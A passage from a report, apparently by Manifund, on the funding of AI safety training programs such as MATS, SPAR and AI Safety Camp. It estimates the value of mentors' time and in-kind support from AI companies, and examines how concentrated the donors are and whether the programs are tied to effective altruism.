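Employers lose research when their employees mentor during working hours, and employees who mentor in the evenings give up their own free time. In the winter 2023–24 survey, 74% of mentors who responded said mentoring took time from their projects outside MATS, and 95% said taking another fellow would slow their own work.

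The table illustrates what the time might be worth in a year with 200 fellows, each in the program for 12 weeks. It isn't an estimate from MATS's accounts.

| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Mentor's time per fellow each week | 1 hour | 3 hours |
| Cost per hour | $175 | $690 |
| Value of all mentors' time | $420,000 | $4,968,000 |
| Part given by AI companies' employees | $63,000 (15%) | $2,484,000 (50%) |
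| Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures' share of MATS's 2025 cash and mentors' time | 94% | 77% |
| AI companies' share of the same total | 0.3% | 9.6% |

The low hourly cost is Kidd's rough figure of $350,000 a year for a junior engineer at a leading AI company, divided by 2,000 working hours. He guessed that more senior people earned over $1 million a year, or $500 an hour, but said he had no private data.

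The high cost comes from MATS's own survey. MATS asked mentors how large a grant would be worth as much to them as its research managers' help, and how many productive hours that help had saved them. Among mentors who had saved time, the value averaged $690 per hour saved. This is probably too high, because research managers also helped in ways that didn't save time. Only about 15 mentors answered each question.

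The other assumptions could be wrong in either direction. The table counts an hour-long meeting with four fellows as four hours, which overstates the time spent. It may also leave out time spent reading drafts and choosing applicants. The 15% comes from the 15 mentors identified above, and the 50% is a generous upper guess.

AI companies' share also depends on the budget it is compared with. The high-case share of 10% is based on MATS's 2025 cash, which included money for later years. It rises to 19% when compared with the $8.2 million estimate for 200 fellows' places, plus mentors' time. That is probably too high, because the estimate leaves out many shared costs.

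Coefficient Giving indirectly pays for some mentors' time through grants to their employers. Redwood Research, whose staff mentor at MATS, has a Coefficient grant of more than $70 million. If Coefficient had paid the full salary of every mentor who didn't work for an AI company, its share in the high case would be 87% instead of 77%. The true figure would be between the two, because some mentors work for universities, governments or organizations with other donors.

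These figures measure what the time would cost to replace. The companies may have given up much less, because mentors also get help with their research. Fellows in the Anthropic stream are usually first or joint first author of a paper, and the company sees how potential employees work before hiring them.

### Sponsorship by AI companies

No AI company appears among the cash donors on MATS's list for 2024 or 2025. The list also shows no company paying for particular fellows' places. A company's employee could have given through a donor-advised fund, but the two gifts on the list from funds that are mainly donor-advised total only $94,000.

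The project session that opens the Anthropic stream is the clearest example of a company-run event. Dozens of researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI, Redwood and other organizations describe projects they want to supervise, and fellows then have about a week to try out the projects. If 40 researchers each spent half a day on the session, their time would be worth $28,000 at the low hourly cost above.

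Prizes would be harder to trace. If a company paid the winners of a research competition directly, the money would not appear in the organizer's accounts, even though the prize might be the reason people took part.

Companies have committed much larger sums to AI safety research. The table shows the main examples, and Manifund describes each of them.

| Source | Size | Company backers | Known to have reached a training program? |
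|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund | More than $10 million, including philanthropic money | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI | No |
| Alignment Project, run by the UK AI Security Institute | More than £27 million, including philanthropic money | Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and others | No |
| Call for research on safety among multiple AI agents | Up to $10 million, including public and philanthropic money | Google DeepMind, Google.org | No awards announced by November 1, 2026 |
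| Mercor AI Safety Fund | $5 million | Mercor, which sells AI training data | No |
| NVIDIA's compute for UK research | "Valued at $250 million" over five years | NVIDIA | No |

The AI Safety Fund shows why this money may not reach training programs. Four leading AI companies set it up in 2023 through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, and donors including Jaan Tallinn added to it. The forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 recipients that shared more than $5 million, including Apollo Research, the California Institute of Technology and the University of Toronto. All 11 grants were for research projects, such as a monitor to catch AI agents scheming against their users. The fund plans to spend what it has left on narrowly defined research, so training programs are unlikely to get any of it.

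A training program could still benefit indirectly. For instance, MATS alumni co-founded Apollo, so some of the fund's money supports people who trained at MATS. But Apollo received its grant after they had trained, so the grant can't count toward the cost of their training.

NVIDIA's commitment could matter more in future because it is for UK research on the safety and security of AI agents, and several training programs are in London. If 1% of the compute went to their participants, that share would be worth $500,000 a year at NVIDIA's valuation, about twice the total value of the credits that MATS has put a dollar value on since 2024.

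### Offices, governments and universities

Some MATS fellows work in other organizations' offices. The Alignment Research Center, for example, hosts its fellows at its Berkeley office. If the center provided those desks for free, MATS's accounts would not include their cost.

The winter 2023–24 cohort gives a rough estimate of how much donated office space could be worth. Of the 36 fellows who stayed for an extension, about 20 worked at the London Initiative for Safe AI and four at FAR Labs in Berkeley. At an assumed $1,000 a month, 24 desks for the three-and-a-half-month extension would cost about $86,000, or 1.4% of MATS's cash gifts in 2024. This is an upper limit on the donated value, because MATS or the fellows may have paid rent.

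Discounted rent is harder to spot than free space. MATS held the main part of that program at Lighthaven in Berkeley, which it used for housing and work. If Lighthaven's owner charged less than the market rate, MATS's accounts would show only the rent it paid, and the program would look cheaper than it was.

Governments mostly contribute through their employees. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, worked with MATS fellows in summer 2026. If its staff provided 5% of the total mentoring time, that time would be worth between $21,000 and $248,000 a year in the illustration above. Universities contribute in the same way when their academics mentor.

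Government research grants can also pay for training that has no separate budget. AI Forge, a joint program of two US agencies, offers universities about $1.5 million each for a year of work on topics such as interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally. A doctoral student on one of these projects might learn many of the same skills as a MATS fellow. But the grant funds university research, so it doesn't belong in the budget of any program in this report.

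### Donors who stay unnamed

Unnamed donors gave MATS only $94,000 in cash through Vanguard Charitable and Schwab Charitable in 2024 and 2025, or 0.3% of its cash gifts for those years.

Pooled funds leave a larger gap in the databases. When the grant platform Lightcone Commons launched in July 2026, it published a tentative list of funders who were to give about $24 million in total, including at least $5 million from two anonymous donors. By November the platform expected to grant about $45 million in its first round, but its site no longer mentioned the anonymous donors and gave amounts for only two funders, about $4 million in total. A training program funded in this round may therefore be unable to tell the public whose money it received.

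Some funds describe their donors without naming them. The Astralis Foundation, which pools money for AI safety work in Asia and Europe, says it has "well over a dozen donors across several countries" and that none of them dominates. If that is right, a grant from Astralis would make a program less dependent on any one person, though outsiders couldn't check who gave the money. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund has raised more than $30 million from several donors, but it hasn't published how much each gave, so one of them could have supplied most of it.

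Small donors can matter more than the size of their gifts suggests, as they did in AI Safety Camp's public appeal.

### Participants who work unpaid or bring their own money

SPAR relies heavily on unpaid work. *Mentor*, a 2025 listing on the effective altruism movement's website, describes SPAR as a volunteer program that asks participants for 5 to 20 hours a week over three months. Kairos reported 309 participants and 80 projects that fall. At $30 an hour, the rate MATS fellows received in winter 2023–24, 12 weeks of the SPAR participants' time would be worth between $560,000 and $2.2 million.

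SPAR's mentors also contribute their time, and SPAR has asked most of them for 2 to 12 hours a week. Assuming one mentor per project and $50 an hour, a modest rate because SPAR accepts graduate students as mentors, that time is worth between $96,000 and $576,000. The program has grown since then, with more than 130 projects advertised for spring 2026.

Participants' unpaid work is only partly a donation, because they also join to learn and to improve their job prospects, as university students do. But the program couldn't run on its current budget if it had to pay them, so a funder's share of the program's cash funding overstates how much of the work that funder supports.

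Unpaid work has also helped MATS. In winter 2023–24, 24 people in Nanda's training phase received $4,800 each, while another 15 took part without a stipend because MATS was short of money. Paying them would have cost $72,000. In an earlier MATS survey, 35% of alumni said they would have taken part for free. Partly because of that survey, MATS cut stipends from $40 an hour to $30, which allowed it to accept about 18 more fellows. The survey may have made cutting stipends look easier than it was, since it couldn't include people who had stayed away because the pay was too low.

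Fellows can also give up a salary elsewhere. In the winter cohort, 21% said they might otherwise have worked at a technology company outside AI safety. Someone who turned down a $350,000 job would lose about $81,000 in pay over 12 weeks and receive $19,200 from MATS at its current rate. The $61,600 difference is more than the $40,800 MATS quoted for an additional place. Most fellows give up much less, since many are students and few would have had such an offer.

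In an older version of its *Frequently Asked Questions*, MATS told fellows to find their own funding for an extension, but it now arranges this money itself.

The change could make MATS's budget and its dependence on Coefficient appear to grow suddenly. For autumn 2026, MATS offered extension stipends of $7,680 a month. If 90 fellows from a cohort of 120 stayed for six months, their stipends would cost $4.1 million, not counting housing and compute. A comparison of MATS's budget over time therefore has to include the grants that funders paid directly to fellows in earlier years.

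### Does help from AI companies make programs dependent on them?

Before its career fair in winter 2023–24, MATS asked fellows which organizations they most wanted to meet. Only 23 of the 63 fellows answered, and their top three choices were Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. A commenter under the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* suspected that most fellows could do more good elsewhere, such as at government institutes or new organizations, and asked whether the result reflected MATS's culture. Someone replied that the companies might be popular for other reasons, and that the survey might be a poor guide to what fellows would go on to do.

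The main concern is that mentors influence both what fellows study and what happens to them afterward. In the Anthropic stream, the person who proposed a project normally becomes its main mentor. Fellows can also suggest projects, but they need their mentor's endorsement to get an extension. A fellow who wants a job at Anthropic may also hesitate to choose a project that could embarrass the company. That hope is realistic, since MATS says people from this stream often go on to work at Anthropic, OpenAI or Redwood. MATS and Anthropic are also connected through staff. According to Kidd, a former MATS employee manages Anthropic's external partnerships on AI safety.

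MATS warned in its retrospective that choosing too many mentors with one style of research could unintentionally steer the whole field, because the program was training about 60 people when the field had only about 500 technical researchers.

According to Kidd, a committee of 20 to 40 senior researchers, strategists and heads of organizations rates mentor applicants for MATS, which then adds some mentors to keep a range of topics. Companies therefore don't get mentor places for their employees just by offering the employees' time. But Kidd acknowledged that the committee might have biases, and some of its members may work for those companies.

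Another defense is that the companies would lose something by leaving, because their employees get research help and their safety teams find new staff. That makes a sudden withdrawal less likely, although it doesn't reduce their influence while they stay. One could also argue that safety research is more useful when company employees help design it, because the companies decide which methods to use on their models.

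Whether MATS is dependent is largely a question of how easily it could replace these mentors. The retrospective described mentors' time as the program's limiting constraint, but it also reported that MATS couldn't afford as many fellows as its mentors wanted, which suggests that money was at least as scarce that winter. Mentors have since become more plentiful, with the number of fellows per mentor falling from about 2.7 in winter 2023–24 to 1.2 in summer 2026, although some of the newer mentors may only assist others. MATS could probably still fill a cohort without the 11 Anthropic employees, but mentors with their experience of the newest models would be much harder to find.

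MATS depends less on compute credits than on mentors. Four companies have supplied credits, fellows rarely run out of compute, and MATS could buy most of what it needs. A company could still cause trouble by refusing access to a model that nobody else offers, but it could also refuse a paying customer.

Some funders have rules to protect their independence from AI companies. Astralis accepts no money from major AI companies or their employees. When Coefficient and Good Ventures invest in AI companies, they donate the shares by default to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that they have no financial interest in companies their policy grants might affect. Neither rule would stop a grantee from working with mentors from Anthropic.

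### Which omissions could change the findings?

Support missing from the cash records is unlikely to change the finding that Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures paid for most of MATS in 2025. Their share would fall below half only if the missing support from others was worth more than $19.1 million. That is nearly four times the high estimate for mentors' time, and credits and desks would add at most a few hundred thousand dollars.

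The records are much less reliable on how far MATS relies on AI companies. Counting only cash, it doesn't rely on them at all, but in the high case the companies supplied between a tenth and a fifth of what the program used. In the low case their share is below 1%, but that figure doesn't account for how hard some of their employees would be to replace.

Grant databases leave out unpaid work. This omission matters most for programs with small budgets. AI Safety Camp's organizers ran its ninth edition without pay, and organizers' pay is normally almost the whole cost of a low-budget edition. SPAR's volunteers may give more than $2 million worth of time in a single round. Even if Kairos published SPAR's accounts and all the money in them came from Coefficient, unpaid participants and mentors might still provide most of what the program needs.

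## How far do the funders draw on the same donors, and does that tie programs to effective altruism?

Most of the known money for AI safety training comes from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, the main donors behind Coefficient Giving, and from Jaan Tallinn, the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). Money from both sources also supported the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), and since 2026 Moskovitz and Tallinn have given through some of the same grant rounds. A program that lists three funders may therefore have only one or two donors.

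It is harder to say whether this ties programs to effective altruism (EA), because the records show where the money came from but rarely what a program did to get it.

### Open Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund

Open Philanthropy and the LTFF shared senior staff as well as money. Asya Bergal became the LTFF's chair in February 2021 and joined Open Philanthropy two months later, according to a 2023 update from EA Funds, which ran the LTFF. She planned to step down as chair in October 2023, so the fund's leader also worked for one of its biggest donors for about two and a half years.

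Claire Zabel, Bergal's supervisor at Open Philanthropy, sat on the board of the British charity that housed EA Funds and regularly advised the head of EA Funds. Open Philanthropy had paid all of EA Funds' operating costs over the previous year.

The update announced that the two organizations would separate. Bergal would leave the LTFF, and the head of EA Funds would meet with a board member who didn't work at Open Philanthropy. One reason was to make people more willing to disagree with Open Philanthropy. Its grants to EA Funds had few restrictions, but some fund managers still wanted to give its views more weight than either EA Funds' head or Open Philanthropy's grantmaker thought necessary.

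Open Philanthropy also replaced its fixed grant with its two-for-one matching offer, which was to last six months. EA Funds expected other donors to give the LTFF about $720,000 in that time, which would bring in another $1.44 million from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy would then have supplied 67% of the combined total, compared with 40% to 45% of the LTFF's income in 2022.

The offer could therefore have raised Open Philanthropy's share of the budget while reducing its control over the budget's size, which would depend on other donors. Zabel wrote that the aim was to make the funds less dependent on Open Philanthropy's "perspective on them or evaluation of them". The offer excluded gifts from anyone who seemed to give more than $20 million a year to related causes. That probably ruled out Tallinn, since SFF's total for 2023 was $33 million.

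Tallinn also gave to other grantmakers. His $675,000 gift to the LTFF in 2021 equaled 69% of the grants in the fund's payout report that July. In 2024, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $530,000 of his money for the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, a spin-off from the LTFF. It also listed two grants from him to Longview Philanthropy that year, totaling $1.22 million. These were for general support, so they may have paid for staff instead of further grants.

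### Moskovitz joins the Survival and Flourishing Fund

The Survival and Flourishing Fund named Tallinn as the only funder when it invited applications for 2026. By the time it published its recommendations, Moskovitz had joined him and accounted for $29.03 million (46%) of the $63.13 million recommended.

Manifund calls this the first SFF round with more than one funder, but SFF's list shows that the investor Blake Borgeson and the nonprofit Future of Life Institute also gave in a small 2024 round for hardware research. No training program received money in that round.

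SFF lists each donor's contribution separately, so readers can see whose money went to each recipient. The table shows SFF's 2026 recommendations for five organizations that mainly train people or run research fellowships, and for two policy institutes that run fellowships alongside other work.

| Recipient | Tallinn, guaranteed | Tallinn, matching pledge | Moskovitz | Moskovitz's share of guaranteed money |
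|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Camp | $90,000 | $28,000 | $137,000 | 60% |
| Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative | $340,000 | – | $156,000 | 31% |
| Lens Academy | $186,000 | – | $66,000 | 26% |
| Existential Risk Laboratory, University of Chicago | $19,000 | – | $310,000 | 94% |
| PIBBSS | $82,000 | $482,000 | – | 0% |
| Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) | $552,000 | $274,000 | – | 0% |
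| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) | $10,000 | – | $465,000 | 98% |
| Total | $1,279,000 | $784,000 | $1,134,000 | 47% |

Two funders can draw on the same donor. IAPS has an $11.5 million award from Open Philanthropy, for which Moskovitz was the main source, and has also received smaller sums through SFF. In 2025, all of its SFF money came from Tallinn, so it had two independent backers. In 2026, almost all of its SFF money came from Moskovitz.

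A program can still benefit from having two funders that draw on the same donor, because different people decide on the grants. AI Safety Camp, for example, received Moskovitz's money through SFF after Open Philanthropy had turned it down. But if Moskovitz stopped giving to AI safety, neither funder would have his money to grant.

His arrival also complicates matching pledges, which SFF introduced partly to help recipients find other donors. A commenter on the launch post for Lightcone Commons, a newer grant platform, thought it would be very strange if a Coefficient grant could count as the outside money required for a separate gift from Moskovitz. If a pledge allowed this, a program could meet the matching condition without finding a new donor.

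### Who pays for Lightcone Commons

Lightcone Commons lets donors join or leave at any time, and none of them can block another's grant. In July 2026, its tentative list of funders added up to about $24.3 million, including $10 million (41%) from Tallinn and about $5 million (21%) from Moskovitz.

Tallinn's $10 million depended on other funders giving at least as much. Without Moskovitz, their listed amounts came to about $9.3 million, slightly less than Tallinn required. Two of those amounts were minimums, so the round might have reached the target without him, but one donor's decision could clearly affect the other's.

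Some of the remaining money may also have originally come from the same two fortunes. The LTFF and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund were each to give about $2 million, and both had received money from Tallinn. If all of that money originally came from him or Open Philanthropy, the two fortunes' share would rise from 62% to 78%.

The round has since grown to an expected $45 million. Tallinn and Moskovitz's direct share would be 33% if they gave only what they first planned, and 79% if they supplied all the growth. Without final amounts for each funder, outsiders can't tell whether Lightcone Commons has brought in many new donors.

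At least five of the 15 evaluators confirmed by November have also judged applications for another funder covered here. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, had taken part in SFF's process four times when he wrote *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, and Nate Soares was an SFF evaluator in 2025. Oliver Habryka and Caleb Parikh managed the LTFF, and Lowe Lundin runs its successor.

A shared evaluator could affect a small program as much as a shared donor could. In 2025, Mowshowitz was one of three evaluators on the SFF panel that recommended all of AI Safety Camp's award. If the camp applied to Lightcone Commons, he could support it again. An evaluator who disliked a program could also hurt its chances with two funders at once, as may have happened to the camp in 2023.

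The LTFF's managers had avoided one conflict of interest because Lightcone waived its fees on the LTFF's money. A commenter on *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* thought the bigger risk was that evaluators would favor friends and former colleagues, which is hard to avoid in such a small field.

### How several names reduce to two fortunes

The table shows how much of each funder's money came from the two fortunes. The first row covers every cause Coefficient supports, so the share for AI safety could differ.

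| Funder and period | Moskovitz and Tuna | Tallinn | Others or unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, 2025 | about 80% | – | about 20% |
| LTFF, 2022 income | 40% to 45%, through Open Philanthropy | unknown | up to 60% |
| SFF, 2025 round | – | 100% | – |
| SFF, 2026 main round | 46% | 54% | – |
| Lightcone Commons, list at launch | 21% | 41% | 38% |

Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures and SFF together supplied 97% of the cash MATS reported for 2025. SFF's share was only 1.4%, so MATS depended almost entirely on the fortune behind Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures.

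AI Safety Camp's money was less concentrated. Tallinn accounts for 60% of its known awards since 2021, including pledges but excluding its FTX award, and Moskovitz for 18%. The LTFF provided the other 21%, some of which probably came from Open Philanthropy.

The larger fortune is unlikely to run out soon. Fortune's *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (2025) puts it at $20 billion, so the $1 billion Coefficient expected to commit in 2026 would be about 5% of it. The couple signed the Giving Pledge in 2010, publicly promising to give away at least half their wealth. The programs are more likely to lose funding because the couple's priorities change than because the money runs out.

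### Has new money reached the programs?

Several other funders expanded quickly in 2026. The amounts below are Manifund's estimates and forecasts. The last column covers the training programs discussed in earlier sections.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Known support for those programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | MATS, BlueDot, ARENA, SPAR's parent and others |
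| OpenAI Foundation | – | $250 million | No list of AI grants published |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | None identified |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | None identified |
| Astralis Foundation | unknown | $100 million | None identified |
| SFF | $35 million | $64 million | MATS, AI Safety Camp, PIBBSS and others |
| Lightcone Commons | – | $45 million | No results published by November 1 |
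| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15 million | $40 million | None identified |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | – | about $10 million | None identified |
| Four smaller grantmakers | $17 million | $43 million | Small gifts to MATS through Manifund; LTFF grants before 2025 |
| Total | about $566 million | about $1.85 billion | |

The four smaller grantmakers are Schmidt Sciences, BlueDot, Manifund and the Transformative AI Fund, which replaced the LTFF.

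On these figures, Coefficient's share of the total would fall from 72% to 54%, even though its giving would more than double. If outside donors provide a fifth of Coefficient's money in both years, the combined share of Moskovitz, Tuna and Tallinn would fall from about 64% to 47%. These percentages are rough because Coefficient's $1 billion also covers other catastrophic risks, some money appears in more than one row, and Astralis's 2025 figure is missing.

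AI safety funding is therefore becoming less concentrated, but funding for the training programs shows no clear sign of this yet. No known grant to these programs comes from the OpenAI Foundation, Longview, Macroscopic, Astralis or GTR. Longview rarely publishes its grants, so its clients may support some of the programs. The $40.5 million that BlueDot says it has raised beyond its known awards from Open Philanthropy could also include money from new funders.

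The closest matches are organizations that may do some training alongside other work. Astralis supports the Singapore AI Safety Hub, but so does Tallinn, who is due to give it up to $970,000 through SFF's 2026 round. GTR has funded Safe AI Germany. GTR's money is easier to count as new because its main donor is the German technology investor Jan Beckers, who in September 2026 committed €50 million over three to seven years.

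*Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026), a joint call for proposals from Astralis Foundation and Macroscopic, might provide the first clear case. It offers around $10 million for work on how countries other than the US and China can make AI safer. One of its themes is "growing the field", which could include training. Applications closed on October 23, and the foundations expected to decide within eight weeks.

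People who work at AI companies may be the next large source of money. The LTFF's closing post described strong interest in how to give away billions of dollars from them. Programs that accepted this money would rely less on Moskovitz and Tallinn but could come to rely on donors whose wealth depends on the companies that the programs' graduates study. The OpenAI Foundation raises the same concern because it owns a large stake in OpenAI.

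### The case that funding ties programs to effective altruism

A program can avoid the words "effective altruism" and recruit from outside the movement but still rely on funders that grew out of it. If it can't replace their money, its leaders have a reason to choose topics, staff and participants those funders will like. They may do this without being told to, just as some fund managers at EA Funds believed they should give Open Philanthropy's views more weight.

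InfluenceWatch, a conservative project that profiles nonprofits, takes a broad version of this view. It describes Coefficient as part of Moskovitz and Tuna's grantmaking network and links its founders to effective altruism. But some of its information is old. It says the network has given almost $1.2 billion, whereas Coefficient Giving (2025) reported directing more than $4 billion. Its profile can show who pays, but not what recipients do differently as a result.

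Remmelt Ellen gives a more specific account, though secondhand, of an organization that had to choose research topics to suit Open Philanthropy's staff. If true, it would be direct evidence that a funder influenced a program's content. But it would show influence by only one funder, and the staff might have preferred those topics for scientific reasons that had little to do with EA.

Coefficient Giving's own statements give some support to the view that its funding ties programs to effective altruism. When it changed its name, it answered "Nope" to a question on the EA Forum about whether its relationship with the movement had changed, and added that it still saw EA as a community of people who shared many of its goals. The new name therefore isn't evidence that the programs it funds have moved further from the movement.

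### The case that a donor's history isn't control

In the same reply, Coefficient said it does a lot of work outside traditional EA causes. Tuna has also distanced herself from the idea that one movement has all the answers, telling The Chronicle of Philanthropy that "there isn't one right answer about how to do the most good."

Coefficient's work on other causes is weak evidence about its AI grants, however, because AI safety is itself one of the causes EA is best known for, and the team that funds much of the training used to have "Effective Altruism" in its name. A better argument against a tie to EA is that BlueDot's awards were for general support, which leaves the curriculum to BlueDot, and that Horizon has said it doesn't select fellows for their belief in long-term dangers from AI.

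The Chronicle also describes an early donor that clearly didn't gain lasting control. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, when OpenAI was a little-known nonprofit, and its head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement. OpenAI later raised far more money elsewhere and became one of the world's leading AI companies. Few people would now describe it as dependent on effective altruism.

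The comparison is limited because MATS and most other training programs can't raise money from investors in the same way. Still, it suggests that a donor's origins matter less than how easily the recipient could replace the money.

Tallinn's money seems more independent of effective altruism than Coefficient's. His published priorities include legal limits on AI development, and he funds groups well outside EA. In 2026 he gave $295,000 through SFF to the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank. Habryka says Tallinn recruits people with quite different views and gives them wide freedom to choose grants. PIBBSS's reliance on Tallinn is therefore weak evidence of a tie to the movement.

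Both sides can overlook how much funders shape a field by choosing which programs survive. Ellen's part of AI Safety Camp supported projects on restricting AI, which Tallinn also favors, and Tallinn became the camp's main donor. The camp didn't have to change its views to get his money. But if every large donor preferred the same kind of program, the field could reflect their preferences even if each program chose its own curriculum.

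### What evidence would separate the two views?

The table lists four kinds of evidence that could show whether funding gives the movement a hold over programs.

| Evidence | What would suggest a tie to EA | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| Grant conditions | Rules about recruits' beliefs or EA content in courses | No such rule is known for any of these programs |
| Refusals | Strong programs losing money because they are distant from EA | Open Philanthropy gave AI Safety Camp nothing in 2023 and published no reason |
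| Board seats | A funder's staff helping to govern the programs it pays for | Zabel was on the board of the charity that housed GovAI |
| Changes in a funder's preferences | Programs changing what they teach soon afterward | BlueDot moved away from its early course on alternative proteins, for unknown reasons |

The board seat is the clearest formal link, because Zabel also led Open Philanthropy's work on growing the EA community. But the charity hosted many projects, and nothing suggests that its board chose what any fellowship taught.

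BlueDot is reluctant to pay for degrees, which Coefficient used to support. This is some evidence that Coefficient doesn't closely control BlueDot, but it would be stronger if the two had disagreed publicly, since Coefficient may have agreed with the change or even wanted it.

SFF's 2026 round shows that funders sometimes act on what recipients say. Besides withdrawing its recommendation for John Wentworth, SFF did not process some applications its evaluators had wanted to fund, according to a September update from Ethan Ashkie, who runs the company behind SFF's process. The company doesn't want to recommend work that would foreseeably make public debate about AI more hostile. These decisions don't show that SFF expects loyalty to EA, but a program director who read about them might become more careful in public.

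In the best-documented case of EA itself limiting grants, risks to the LTFF's host, the Centre for Effective Altruism, affected which grants the fund's head would consider. A training program whose fiscal sponsor is an EA organization could face similar limits, even if all its money came from elsewhere.

Rejected applications would be the most useful evidence. If Coefficient published them with its reasons, researchers could compare programs that had similar results but different ties to EA. Instead, it now explains fewer of its decisions. On the podcast *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, Habryka argued that Open Philanthropy had won Moskovitz's trust by showing its reasoning in detail and had since largely stopped doing so. Habryka runs a competing platform, so he has an interest in the criticism, but it fits the fact that the short explanations Open Philanthropy used to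 publish with its grants have disappeared.
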